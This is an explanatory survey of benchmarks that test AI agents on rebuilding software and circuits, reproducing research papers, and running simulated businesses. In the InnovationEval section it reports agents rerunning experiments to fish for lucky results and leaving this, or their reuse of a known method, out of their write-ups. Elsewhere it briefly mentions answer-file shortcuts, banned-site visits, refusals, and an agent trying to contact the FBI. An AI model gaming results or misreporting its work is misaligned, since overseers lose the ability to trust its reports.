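In June, Opus 4.7 had the highest overall solve rate at 56%. GPT-5.5 followed at 44% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. All the tested models could reliably rebuild the small programs, but none solved any of the large ones. Failed copies still typically passed at least 90% of their tests. Epoch AI thought that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

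The run in The Decoder's title attempted one of the largest programs. It lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. Since no model solved a large program, the run evidently did not produce a complete copy. There was earlier evidence, though, that larger budgets would help. Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026) repeats Epoch AI's report that agents were still making progress on harder tasks when they ran out of tokens. Epoch AI thought that with more tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 could plausibly rebuild Pkl, a programming language and the hardest target in the April results.

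Such attempts do not always cost less with newer models. GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1.

Epoch AI's leaderboard has since dropped the small programs and now uses the 15 medium and large ones, each in two programming languages. One is usually Go, a common language, and the other is Ada, which appears far less in models' training data. Models get three attempts at each of the 30 tasks, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. The 19-day run would have exceeded the new time limit. Scores on this version are not comparable with the 56% from June, which included the small, easy programs.

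### Why the first results differed

The table compares the conditions behind the first ProgramBench results and the June MirrorCode results.

| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200 | 25 |
| Tests the agent can see | none | about two-thirds |
| Limit per attempt | 6 hours and 1,000 steps | 1 billion tokens, or more for large programs |
| Example of Opus 4.7's costs | $3.81 per task on average | $251 for gotree |
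| Threshold for solving a task | 100% of tests | 100% of tests |
| Tasks Opus 4.7 solved | 0% | 56% |

The threshold for a full solution is the same, so it cannot explain the difference by itself, but it does increase the effect of other factors. When one failed test fails the whole task, anything that helps the agent find its last few errors can turn a near miss into a full solution.

Visible tests probably help most. An agent in ProgramBench can get correct answers from the original program, but it does not know which inputs the grader will use. A MirrorCode agent has hundreds of examples, and the held-out tests are likely to resemble them because they come from the same sources. If the visible tests include a file with tied word counts, the agent discovers the problem without having to think of it.

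MirrorCode's tests also show the agent whether it has finished. An agent in ProgramBench may submit after spending $4 because everything it thought to check seems to work. In MirrorCode, a list of failed tests would give the same agent a reason to continue, and the larger budget would let it. This would explain why ProgramBench's limits rarely stopped an agent even though extra computing power seemed to help in MirrorCode.

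The mini-SWE-agent scaffold gives models little beyond a terminal, which makes them easier to compare. MirrorCode's scaffold is also simple, but it adds the scoring tool and a way to condense long histories.

The choice of programs matters too. MirrorCode's developers spent a lot of time checking its targets by hand and removing unfair ones. Doing this for 200 programs would have been very laborious. ProgramBench accepts almost any project that compiles into a program, and its tests are written to reach code that earlier tests missed.

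Yang and colleagues varied the programming language and internet access, but not whether the tests were visible, so their results cannot show how much each cause contributed. A useful experiment would run one model on the same programs with and without visible tests, at several budgets. The steep rise in ProgramBench scores after May shows that most of its tasks were possible, contrary to some critics' fears, although an almost solvable task can still contain a few unfair tests.

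Training with visible tests resembles ordinary engineering, where developers can usually run their project's tests. But hiding all the tests makes the agent decide what to check, which is closer to work that arrives without any tests.

### Rebuilding an application from its screen

Command-line programs are easy to compare because they print text. Most software that people use has a graphical interface, which is harder to compare because two versions of an app can work equally well while looking different. *SWE-Recreation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the rebuilding task to 54 graphical applications, including Reddit, Trello, Google Maps and Minesweeper. Of these, 28 are websites and 26 are Android apps.

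The agent sees the application only through screenshots and can act on it only by pointing, tapping, swiping and typing. It gets no documentation or list of features. It explores the application for as long as it likes, builds a working replica and checks it. It never sees the grader's checklist of 1,446 requirements. A typical requirement is a sequence of actions with an expected result, such as creating an object and finding it in another view. About one in five requires the replica to keep its data after a reload or restart. Xu and colleagues left out whatever they could not reproduce on one machine, including payments, live data and features that involve several users.

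The grader is a language model, GPT-6-Astra, which operates the replica through its screen and tests each requirement. It gives full credit for a working feature, half for a partly working one, a quarter for a placeholder and nothing for a broken one. An application's score is the average. This check is looser than comparing text, and the evidence for its accuracy is limited. Four experts reviewed 20 samples of the grader's work and agreed with more than 95% of the judgments they examined.

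Xu and colleagues compared five systems on 42 of the applications, with one attempt per system at each:

| System | Average score | Requirements fully reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.530 | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 0.472 | 18.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.362 | 13.5% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 0.352 | 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.277 | 5.2% |

More than half of the best score, Kimi K3's 0.530, came from partial credit. Requirements it fully reproduced contributed 0.229, and partly working features and placeholders contributed the other 0.301. The replicas were therefore much further from usable substitutes than a reader might infer from the total score.

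The order of the systems is surprising, since Claude and GPT models lead the other rebuilding benchmarks. Exploration may partly explain it. Opus 4.8 took an average of 59 exploratory actions per application before it started to build, Kimi K3 took 134, and DeepSeek took 168. All of them could have explored more within the limit, and as in ProgramBench, some agents seem to have stopped before they knew enough. Xu and colleagues caution that they did not vary exploration separately, so the pattern does not prove that more exploration would have raised the scores.

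Agents also failed to build things they had seen. Kimi K3 averaged only about 0.60 credit on requirements where a second model judge found evidence that it had reached the relevant part of the application. On the websites, average credit across all systems was highest for browsing and navigation, at 0.487, and lowest for automation and recurring actions, at 0.058. Automatic rules are hard to discover from a screen because their effects may appear only when a later event triggers them. However, the automation figure comes from only two websites and includes 26 of Trello's 36 requirements.

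### Rebuilding a circuit

*ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to computer hardware. Its 18 tasks include processors, an image decoder and a motor controller. The agent sends signals to a simulated circuit's input pins and observes its output pins. It then has to submit a netlist, a list of logic components and the connections between them. The original circuits contain 3,700 to 648,400 components, not counting fixed memory blocks.

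Copying a circuit is stricter than copying most software because the timing must also match. A circuit works in steps called clock cycles, and the copy must produce the right output in the right cycle. An image decoder that gets every pixel right but delivers the result one cycle late fails. Gou and colleagues use 2,808 held-out tests covering 37.3 million clock cycles in total.

They also score efficiency, which ProgramBench ignores. Let F be the share of tests that the copy passes, weighted by the number of clock cycles in each. Let S be the original's power use, delay and area, each divided by the copy's, with the three ratios multiplied together. The total reward is:

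0.5F + 0.5S if the copy passes every test, and 0.5F otherwise

A copy identical to the original would therefore score 1, and a more efficient one could score higher. An agent gets no credit for efficiency until its circuit passes every test, because otherwise it could save power by leaving out part of the circuit.

Six models attempted each task three times in each of two versions. In one version, the functional pins had anonymous names, while in the other the agent also learned what the circuit was for and what each pin did. The models passed every test in 15.7% of attempts in both versions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra did so in 87 of their 216 attempts, or about 40%, while the other four models did so in 15 of 432, or about 3%.

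The extra information raised the average share of tests passed from 28.3% to 31.8%, but most of that gain came from three tasks, and the uncertainty range includes zero. In the anonymous version, agents worked out the exact type of circuit themselves and acted on it in 183 of 324 attempts, but only 44 of those attempts passed every test. Knowing that a circuit is a network controller, for example, does not reveal how its designer handled every unusual message.

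In one attempt to rebuild an Ethernet circuit, which sends data over a local network, Opus 5.5 missed the full score because it left out a single experiment. It tested addresses near the boundary of the network and corrected its circuit accordingly, but it never tried 255.255.255.255, which is used to send a message to every machine nearby. The original circuit sent such messages at once, while the copy treated the address as a distant machine and tried to look up a route. The copy failed 25 of the 169 tests. In each of its other five attempts, Opus 5.5 passed them all.

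Near misses of this kind were common, with 25 failed circuits scoring above 99% on function. Of the 43 combinations of model, task and version that produced at least one full pass, only 23 did so on all three attempts. Of the 102 circuits that passed every test, only 11 had a better combined score for power, delay and area than the original.

### Products and libraries built from requests

Developers who build a new product have no finished version to run. Some benchmarks still ask the agent to rebuild known software, but describe it in words. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) uses 17 web products modelled on popular software. The agent receives 241 feature requests in sequence across the products, much as users of the software company Replit ask its agent for one feature after another. An agent with a browser grades each product only after it is finished, using 544 test plans in total, an average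 of 32 per product. A product passes only if it passes every plan.

The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of attempts. As in ProgramBench, which has more tests, a high pass rate on individual tests can leave a much lower chance of passing them all. If 32 plans each had an independent 98% chance of passing, all of them would pass about 52% of the time. The stricter figure is often more relevant to a customer, since an online shop whose checkout fails is of little use even if the rest of the site works.

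Over three releases of one model family, the share of products that worked on the first attempt rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost per attempt fell by more than half. That result covers only the eight products that Catasta has made public. No model with freely available weights produced a fully working product.

*NL2Repo-Pro* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes larger projects in the same way. Its 150 tasks come from real software libraries with a median of 74,000 lines, more than eight times the median in ProgramBench. The agent builds each library without seeing the original, using a specification for each feature and an overview that shows which features depend on others. Qi and colleagues criticize both common ways of scoring such work, because an all-or-nothing verdict doesn't show how much of a library works and the share of tests passed can exaggerate it.

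These written requests remove much of the guesswork that makes ProgramBench hard, but when a request is ambiguous, the agent has no original program to check.

### A compiler written outside a benchmark

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini described a project at Anthropic in which a team of Claude agents, working in parallel, wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. ProgramBench also includes a C compiler, tinycc, but Carlini's project differed in how the result was tested. His agents could use tests while they worked, and the finished compiler was judged on whether it could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and whether the compiled kernel would run.

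Compiling the kernel is a demanding check because the kernel was written for practical use and combines C features in ways that a test writer might not consider. A serious compiler mistake would probably stop the kernel from compiling or make it crash. The check also tolerates harmless differences, since two compilers can produce different instructions from the same code and both kernels can work. But a running kernel is little evidence of how the compiler handles faulty code or whether the compiler's own code is easy to maintain.

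Yang and colleagues cite the project among several reports that teams of agents can do well on long programming jobs. They used a single agent for ProgramBench because teams have shown no consistent advantage on bug-fixing tests. One successful compiler is not enough to show whether teams do better, since it provides no failure rate and no comparison with a single agent on the same budget.

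## Tests of agents reproducing published research

A published study, like an existing program, gives an agent a finished result to match. The difficulty of reproducing it depends mainly on how much of the original work the agent receives.

| What the agent gets | What it has to do | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| The study's code and data | Run the code and report the results | All 39 tasks solved |
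| The text of the paper | Write the code and repeat the experiments | 33.7% on a weighted list of criteria |
| A research problem and an existing method to beat | Find a method as good as one in a paper it has never seen | 15% of the human method's gain |

### Rerunning a study's own code

Rerunning someone else's code often fails. Researchers may not record which versions of software libraries they used, and old libraries may not work on new machines. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) collected surveys of studies that had released their code and data. Replicators failed to fully reproduce 128 of 203 studies in economics, 484 of 1,008 in finance and 10 of 28 in machine learning.

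Siegel and colleagues built their benchmark of 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and the social sciences, with each paper providing a task at three levels of difficulty. At the easy level, the agent gets the output of a successful run and only has to find the answers in it. At the medium level, it also has to run the code, but gets a file that sets up the right software. At the hard level, it has to install the software itself and work out which command to run.

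The agent then answers questions about the output, such as the accuracy of a neural network after ten rounds of training. It passes only if every answer is right. Some programs give slightly different results each time, so Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result of another run should fall 95% of the time. The grader accepts any answer in that range. Only 17 of the 181 questions needed this allowance.

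In September 2024, the best agent solved 21% of the hard tasks in CORE-Bench. By December 2025, the benchmark's developers had declared it solved. Sayash Kapoor explains in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Nicholas Carlini ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and got far better results than the developers had with their own scaffold. The automatic grader gave this combination 77.8%, according to the leaderboard's page on *Claude Code*, but some of the apparent failures were grading errors. Correcting them by hand brought the score close to the maximum.

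Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, then checked the hard tasks and found 15 errors, including wrong reference answers and tasks that nobody could solve. In another 20 tasks, an agent could take a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a file left over from an earlier run. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these problems. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in a corrected set, and several other systems solved 38. Two systems also solved all 19 tasks in a separate set, drawn mostly from engineering and physics, but with so few tasks the true success rate could be as low as about 83%.

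The scaffold made a large difference for some models. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the corrected tasks in OpenAI's Codex scaffold but 51.3% in the benchmark's original one, where Opus 4.6 got its perfect score. When agents found the cause of a fault in the original code and fixed it, they succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% when they abandoned that code and wrote their own.

Nadgir and colleagues also tested whether agents save people time. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes with an agent and sometimes without any AI. Reproduction took 2.11 times as long without AI. The real difference may be larger, because five of the 25 unaided attempts reached the three-hour limit and none of the attempts with an agent did. The agent did all the work in 19 of its 25 sessions. The study did not measure accuracy, because nobody had independently confirmed the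 right answers.

These near-perfect scores apply to papers whose code is known to run. Siegel and colleagues chose 90 projects from 5,090 on the code-sharing site CodeOcean, requiring code that finished within 45 minutes, ran with a fairly simple command and gave stable results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticizes this as a bias towards projects that are already reproducible. The selection makes grading reliable but leaves out the broken projects that replicators would most want help with.

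### Rebuilding experiments from the text

In *PaperBench*, which OpenAI released in April 2025, the agent has to write all the code itself. The benchmark uses 20 papers that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) selected for special presentation in 2024. Repeating one would take a human expert at least several days. An attempt has five stages:

1. The agent receives the paper and a short addendum in which the original researchers clarify missing or ambiguous details. It does not see the grading criteria.
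2. It writes the code and runs experiments. In OpenAI's main tests it had one graphics processor (GPU) and up to 12 hours. It may use the internet, but not the original code or anyone else's replication. OpenAI searched the agents' logs for banned sites and gave a score of zero to 10 of 646 runs.
3. It submits its code, with a script that reruns everything needed to produce the results.
4. The grader copies the submission to a clean machine and runs the script. This makes it easier to distinguish real results from numbers that the agent typed into a file.
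5. A language model judges the submission and its output against a rubric.

Writing the rubrics was the slowest part of building the benchmark. OpenAI wrote each rubric with one of the paper's researchers, which took several weeks per paper. Each rubric is a tree that starts with the requirement to reproduce the paper's main contributions, then branches into individual experiments and smaller requirements. The branching stops when an expert could check a requirement in less than 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 of these final requirements, and the judge marks each as met or not met.

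There are three types of criterion. A code criterion is met if the agent appears to have written the right program, an execution criterion if the program ran, and a result criterion if the output agrees with the paper. The result criteria alone would be enough to establish a replication, but OpenAI included the other two types to give agents partial credit.

Each item also has a weight, which reflects its importance rather than its difficulty. The score of a branch is the weighted average of the items below it. Take an invented paper about a method for making language models smaller, with weights in brackets:

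| Experiment | Code written | Program ran | Result matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison with an older method (3) | met (1) | met (1) | not met (2) |
| Repeat on larger models (2) | met (1) | not met (1) | not met (2) |
| Test with one component removed (1) | not met (1) | not met (1) | not met (2) |

The grader first scores each experiment:

- Main comparison: (1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 4 = 0.50
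- Larger models: (1 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0) / 4 = 0.25
- Component removed: 0

It then combines them using the weights of the experiments:

(3 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.25 + 1 × 0) / 6 = 0.33

The agent scores 33% without reproducing any results. A low or moderate score can therefore mean either that the agent reproduced part of the paper or that it wrote plausible code for much of the paper without confirming any of it.

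### How accurate the model judge is

The judge considers one criterion at a time. It reads the paper, the rubric and the files in the submission that seem most relevant, up to ten. Judging with OpenAI's o3-mini model cost about $66 per submission.

To test the judge, OpenAI's researchers graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared their verdicts with the judge's. The judge scored 0.83 on F1, a measure that combines how often a verdict is right when the judge gives it with how many of the cases that deserve that verdict the judge finds. A perfect judge would score 1, and random guessing scored 0.49. The larger o1 model scored 0.84 as the judge and cost $830 per paper.

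The judge's verdict was wrong on about 17% of criteria. A rubric with hundreds of criteria averages out some of this error, but not all of it. Suppose the criteria have equal weights and the judge is wrong about 17% of those the agent met and 17% of those it did not. A submission that truly met 20% of them would then score:

0.20 × 0.83 + 0.80 × 0.17 = 0.30

A perfect submission would score only 83%. Actual errors are unlikely to be this evenly divided, but the example shows how a judge's errors can narrow the gap between the scores of weak and strong submissions. Comparisons between systems that used the same judge are therefore more reliable than the individual scores.

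### The first scores and the human baseline

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in OpenAI's main test, averaging 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored 6% or less. Every model except Claude often stopped early, treating the task as finished or a problem as unsolvable. OpenAI then tried a scaffold that prevented the agent from stopping before time ran out and prompted it to work in small steps. This raised o1's score to 24.4% but lowered Claude's to 16.1%, so the ranking depended on the scaffold.

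OpenAI also recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning. They made three independent attempts at each of four papers. After a week, only the person with the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers with complete results, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%.

The o1 agent was ahead at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour, and people overtook it after about 24 hours. The comparison favoured the people, who worked on the papers they felt most confident about and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. OpenAI also compared the people's best attempt with o1's average. Even so, o1's score levelled off so early that more time alone would not have raised it to theirs.

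There seems to be no later comparison of this kind. The September 2026 survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports the same human result and no newer ones, although the models have changed completely since that result.

### Why newer scores range from 30% to 93%

OpenAI also released PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version that skips the rerun on a clean machine and counts only the code criteria, so the agent does not need a GPU and grading costs about 85% less. Developers of new models may report Code-Dev results as "PaperBench", which makes recent progress look greater than it is.

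In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team published scores of up to 93.0% under the heading "PaperBench" and named the variant, Code-Dev, in a footnote. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (April 2026) has the newest scores on the full benchmark, which are far lower.

| System | Variant | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | Code-Dev | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Code-Dev | 90.5% |
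| Claude Fable 5 | Code-Dev | 88.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Code-Dev | 80.3% |
| GLM-5 with the AiScientist scaffold | Full | 33.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash with the AiScientist scaffold | Full | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | Full | 29.5% |

The models and judges differ, but the choice of variant probably explains most of the gap between the two groups. In the invented example above, the submission that scored 33% on the full test would score 83% on Code-Dev, because it contains the code for the two experiments with the most weight. The gap was smaller when OpenAI tested o1, which scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full test. OpenAI found only a weak correlation between the two scores (0.48, where 1 would be perfect) and recommends Code-Dev only as a rough early indication.

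High Code-Dev scores may also reflect contamination, meaning that a model saw the answers during training. The original code for almost all 20 papers is online, and during the test, banning the websites that host it does not remove what a model has already learned. OpenAI thought contamination was unlikely to have affected the models of early 2025, which were trained too soon after the papers came out, but warned that later models might have an advantage.

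The full scores have risen from 21.0% to 33.7% in a year, but they are out of date because they omit GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and anything newer. Comparing them with the human score of 41.4% would be misleading because that score covers only three of the papers.

### Reproduction in physics and engineering

*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) scores leading models on reproducing papers outside machine learning. It has 93 tasks, each based on a different paper, in areas such as computational materials science and the design of radio-frequency filters. It counts a paper as fully reproduced if the agent scores more than 90% on its rubric.

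GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 59.1%, but it fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 papers (14.0%). Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 58.2% and fully reproduced 12, with Claude Opus 5 as a fallback for tasks that Fable refused. Results varied widely by field, with the models tested averaging 84.3% in computational materials science and 34.1% for radio-frequency filters and related surfaces.

GPT-6 Astra scored 72.7% for setting up the scientific model and 69.4% for running it, but only 52.8% for validating the results. Validation matters because a number that matches the paper's may come from the wrong physical model, or from a simulation that stopped before its results had settled, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 points out in *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026). A grader that checked only the final number would miss both mistakes.

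Older models did worse on PRBench, a separate physics benchmark. According to the survey of agent swarms, none of the agents tested on it reproduced a paper from beginning to end.

### Finding a method that has been withheld

In all of these tests, the agent is told what the original researchers did. To test whether agents can find a method themselves, Epoch AI's InnovationEval gives them a problem that people have already solved and withholds the solution. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results.

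The withheld method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a language model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and instructions to develop a new training method that would beat a strong existing one. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

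Epoch AI scored each result as a share of the improvement that SDPO had achieved:

share = (agent's result − existing method's result) / (SDPO's result − existing method's result)

A share of 0% means the agent's method was no better than the existing one, and 100% means it matched SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%. But its method made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time, the share fell to 15%. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

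Both agents also reported better results than their work justified. They repeatedly ran almost identical experiments, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left out its own.

The effect of such reruns can be large. Suppose SDPO improves a score by 10 points, and chance makes scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. An agent that runs a useless method ten times and reports the best result would show an apparent gain of about 3 points on average, or 30% of SDPO's gain. Owen and Bye excluded the gains from reruns, but they had to examine the agents' work to find them.

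Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished its write-up, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it did not mention in its own write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 did not match the original result even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. The agents therefore had trouble making a known idea work, as well as coming up with ideas.

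The experiment covers only one method, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about machine learning research in general. A test of this kind can also expire quickly, since each withheld method is useful only until descriptions of it enter models' training data. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* avoids that problem by using unpublished research questions, but experts then have to judge the answers.

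### Why research results are harder to check than software

A paper reports only the experiments its authors chose to include, whereas an agent can run a reference program on any input. This makes the end state of a task to reproduce a paper less certain than it would be with a program.

Results can vary between runs, so the grader has to allow for some difference. CORE-Bench's prediction interval is a principled way to do this, but three runs are too few to set a narrow range. If the runs gave accuracies of 90.0%, 90.5% and 91.0%, the standard formula would give a range of about 88% to 93%, so an agent could make a small mistake and still pass. More runs would narrow the range, but they would be expensive for studies that train large models.

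Papers also leave out details. The addenda in PaperBench fill some of these gaps, which makes the tasks fairer but easier than ordinary replication, where the original researchers may not reply to questions. Without the addenda, an agent could score low because it made a reasonable but wrong guess about a missing setting.

Some published results may be wrong. OpenAI did not expect even the original researchers' code to get full marks, partly because it was often incomplete or contained bugs. If a bug produced the published number, an agent that implements the method correctly may get a different number and lose credit. This is a particular concern for training, because the score would reward agents for matching the published number even when it is wrong.

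CORE-Bench compares an agent's answers with the output of the original code rather than with the numbers in the paper. This comparison is much more reliable, but if the code contains a mistake, the agent has to reproduce it to pass.

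## Tests of agents running simulated businesses

Unlike a reproduction task, a simulated business gives the agent no original to match. The score depends only on how much money the company has at the end, so it can be used to compare two agents that followed opposite strategies. It also gives partial credit automatically, since attempts that stay in business rarely end with the same balance. The hard part is building the market, because the designer has to decide how customers, suppliers and rivals respond to whatever the agent does.

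### A vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the agent-testing company Andon Labs, has an agent run a very simple business, a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It has to find wholesalers through a search engine, order stock by e-mail, fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A second agent stands in for the person or robot who would do the physical work. Each action advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours.

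Each of these jobs is easy. Backlund and Petersson wanted to know whether an agent could keep doing them sensibly for a long time, an ability they call long-term coherence. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens, but the agent could access only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, so it had to write down anything else it would need later.

A language model, GPT-4o, chooses a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price sensitivity for each product. The simulation uses a formula to calculate daily sales from these values, then adjusts them for the weather, season and day of the week, and adds random noise. A hypothetical drink might have a reference price of $2.00, normal sales of six a day and a sensitivity of 1.5. At $2.50 the price is 25% above the reference, so sales fall by 1.5 × 25%, or 37.5%, to 3.75 a day. If the drink costs $1.00 wholesale,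 the daily profit falls from $6.00 to about $5.63. An agent could discover this by trying a few prices and keeping records.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907. One person with no prior knowledge of the task played for five hours and finished with $844. But both models were unreliable, and each sold nothing in at least one run.

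In its shortest run, Sonnet mistakenly treated its orders as delivered and tried to stock the missing products. It then declared the business closed, and when the simulation kept charging the $2 fee, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the timing of such breakdowns and the point when an agent's history no longer fit in its memory, so they doubt that memory limits were the cause.

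The results also revealed a weakness in the score, which counted unsold stock at its wholesale price as part of net worth. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than the original $500 in cash. In the run where it reached its highest net worth, Sonnet kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from storage. The score did not penalize this buildup of stock, which would worry a real owner.

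### A full year of trading

Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs released in November 2025, scores agents only on their bank balance. The agent again starts with $500 but trades for a simulated year. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens. Epoch AI lists the other changes: some suppliers work against the agent's interests, deliveries may be late or fail, and customers ask for refunds.

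In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 topped the leaderboard with an average of $11,182 over five runs, more than 22 times its starting money. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, about $171 in profit a day. Opus 5's average was about 18% of that total. Epoch AI treats the estimate as a measure of skilled human performance, but it is a projection of what a strategy could earn, and a person playing for a year might also fall well short of it. The estimate is therefore better evidence that agents have room to improve than that people would outperform them.

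### A software company with hidden customers

Running a vending machine involves only a few kinds of decision, and the market is fairly stable. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is a harder test in which the agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. If its cash falls below zero, it goes bankrupt and the run ends.

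The agent can take any number of actions in each simulated week before moving on to the next. It writes Python code to call 34 tools that let it set prices, buy advertising, fund product development, rent computing capacity, negotiate with large clients and post on social media. It can also search 19 database tables of orders, payments, complaints and other records. The market has 26 customer groups, some of which the agent discovers only by paying for research.

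The company's cash changes each day as follows:

Bₜ₊₁ = Bₜ + Sₜ + Aₜ − Kₜ

Bₜ is the cash on day t, Sₜ is the subscription payments due that day, Aₜ is income from advertisements shown inside the product, and Kₜ is the day's costs. The costs cover computing, customer support, product development, advertising, finding new customers and research. Most of these costs come before the income they produce. For example, a customer who costs $50 to attract and pays $20 a month becomes profitable only with the third payment, and only if serving them costs little.

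This delay makes the current balance a poor guide to whether a strategy is working. In its best run, Claude Fable 5 spent its cash down from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30 but finished with $12.6 million. In Vending-Bench 2, by contrast, the model's average balance grew from $500 to about $5,700, fairly steadily after early ups and downs.

### How one customer decides

Each customer has a highest acceptable price and expects better quality as the price approaches it. Let x be the price divided by that highest price. The simulator calculates how demanding the customer is, and turns the result into a required quality:

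demand = w × σ(a(x − l)) + (1 − w) × σ(b(x − h))

required quality = floor + (ceiling − floor) × demand

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The formula blends two such curves, one centred on a low price, l, and one on a high price, h. The values a and b control how steep they are, and w controls the blend. The simulator also keeps the result between a fixed floor and ceiling, which differ from customer to customer.

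A customer accepts a plan if its price is within their limit and its perceived quality meets their requirement. If several plans qualify, the customer picks the one whose quality exceeds the requirement by the most. On each billing date the customer chooses again, and cancels if no plan qualifies.

Suppose a customer will pay at most $50 and has a floor of 20 and a ceiling of 80. Let w = 0.5, a = b = 10, l = 0.3 and h = 0.8 (all these numbers are invented). For a basic plan at $20, x is 0.4:

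demand = 0.5 × σ(1) + 0.5 × σ(−4) = 0.5 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.018 ≈ 0.375

required quality = 20 + 60 × 0.375 ≈ 42.5

The table repeats the calculation for a premium plan at two prices. The last row shows what happens if a rival improves its product and every customer comes to expect 10 more points of quality.

| | Basic at $20 | Premium at $40 | Premium at $35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required quality | 42.5 | 64.8 | 57.5 |
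| Perceived quality | 50 | 68 | 68 |
| Surplus | 7.5 | 3.2 | 10.5 |
| Surplus after the rival's improvement | −2.5 | −6.8 | 0.5 |

With the premium plan at $40, the customer chooses the basic plan and pays $20. A $5 discount on the premium plan would persuade this customer to switch and pay $35. It would also keep the customer after the rival improves, when neither plan would qualify at the original prices. But the agent sees only who subscribes, cancels and complains, not the numbers in the table, and has to work out from thousands of these records whether a discount would be profitable.

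Rivals also respond to the agent's actions. If the agent improves the whole product, they may copy much of the improvement and raise every customer's expectations. They are slower to catch up with improvements aimed at one group of customers. In the runs that Chen and colleagues analysed, Fable 5 put 88% of its development money into targeted improvements, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20. Grok went bankrupt within 59 days in all three of its runs.

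### Sixteen models and a simple program

Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times and ranked them by their best run. A selection of the results, from the July 2026 revision, follows:

| System | Best final cash | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15.76 million | none in its best version |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 runs |
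| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 runs |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 runs |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 runs |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 runs |

Only Fable 5, Sol and Opus 4.8 finished any run with more than the $1 million they started with. Ranking models by their best run hides how unreliable they were. Sol's other two runs went bankrupt around day 190, and across all the models 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. The results don't include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or anything newer, so today's agents may do better.

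The program that beat them all uses no language model. It sets its prices on the first day and never changes them. It sells to a single group of customers. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day advertising to it. It stops this spending if cash falls to $100,000, and it adjusts support and computing capacity to the number of customers and their usage. It does no market research, negotiates with nobody and ignores social media.

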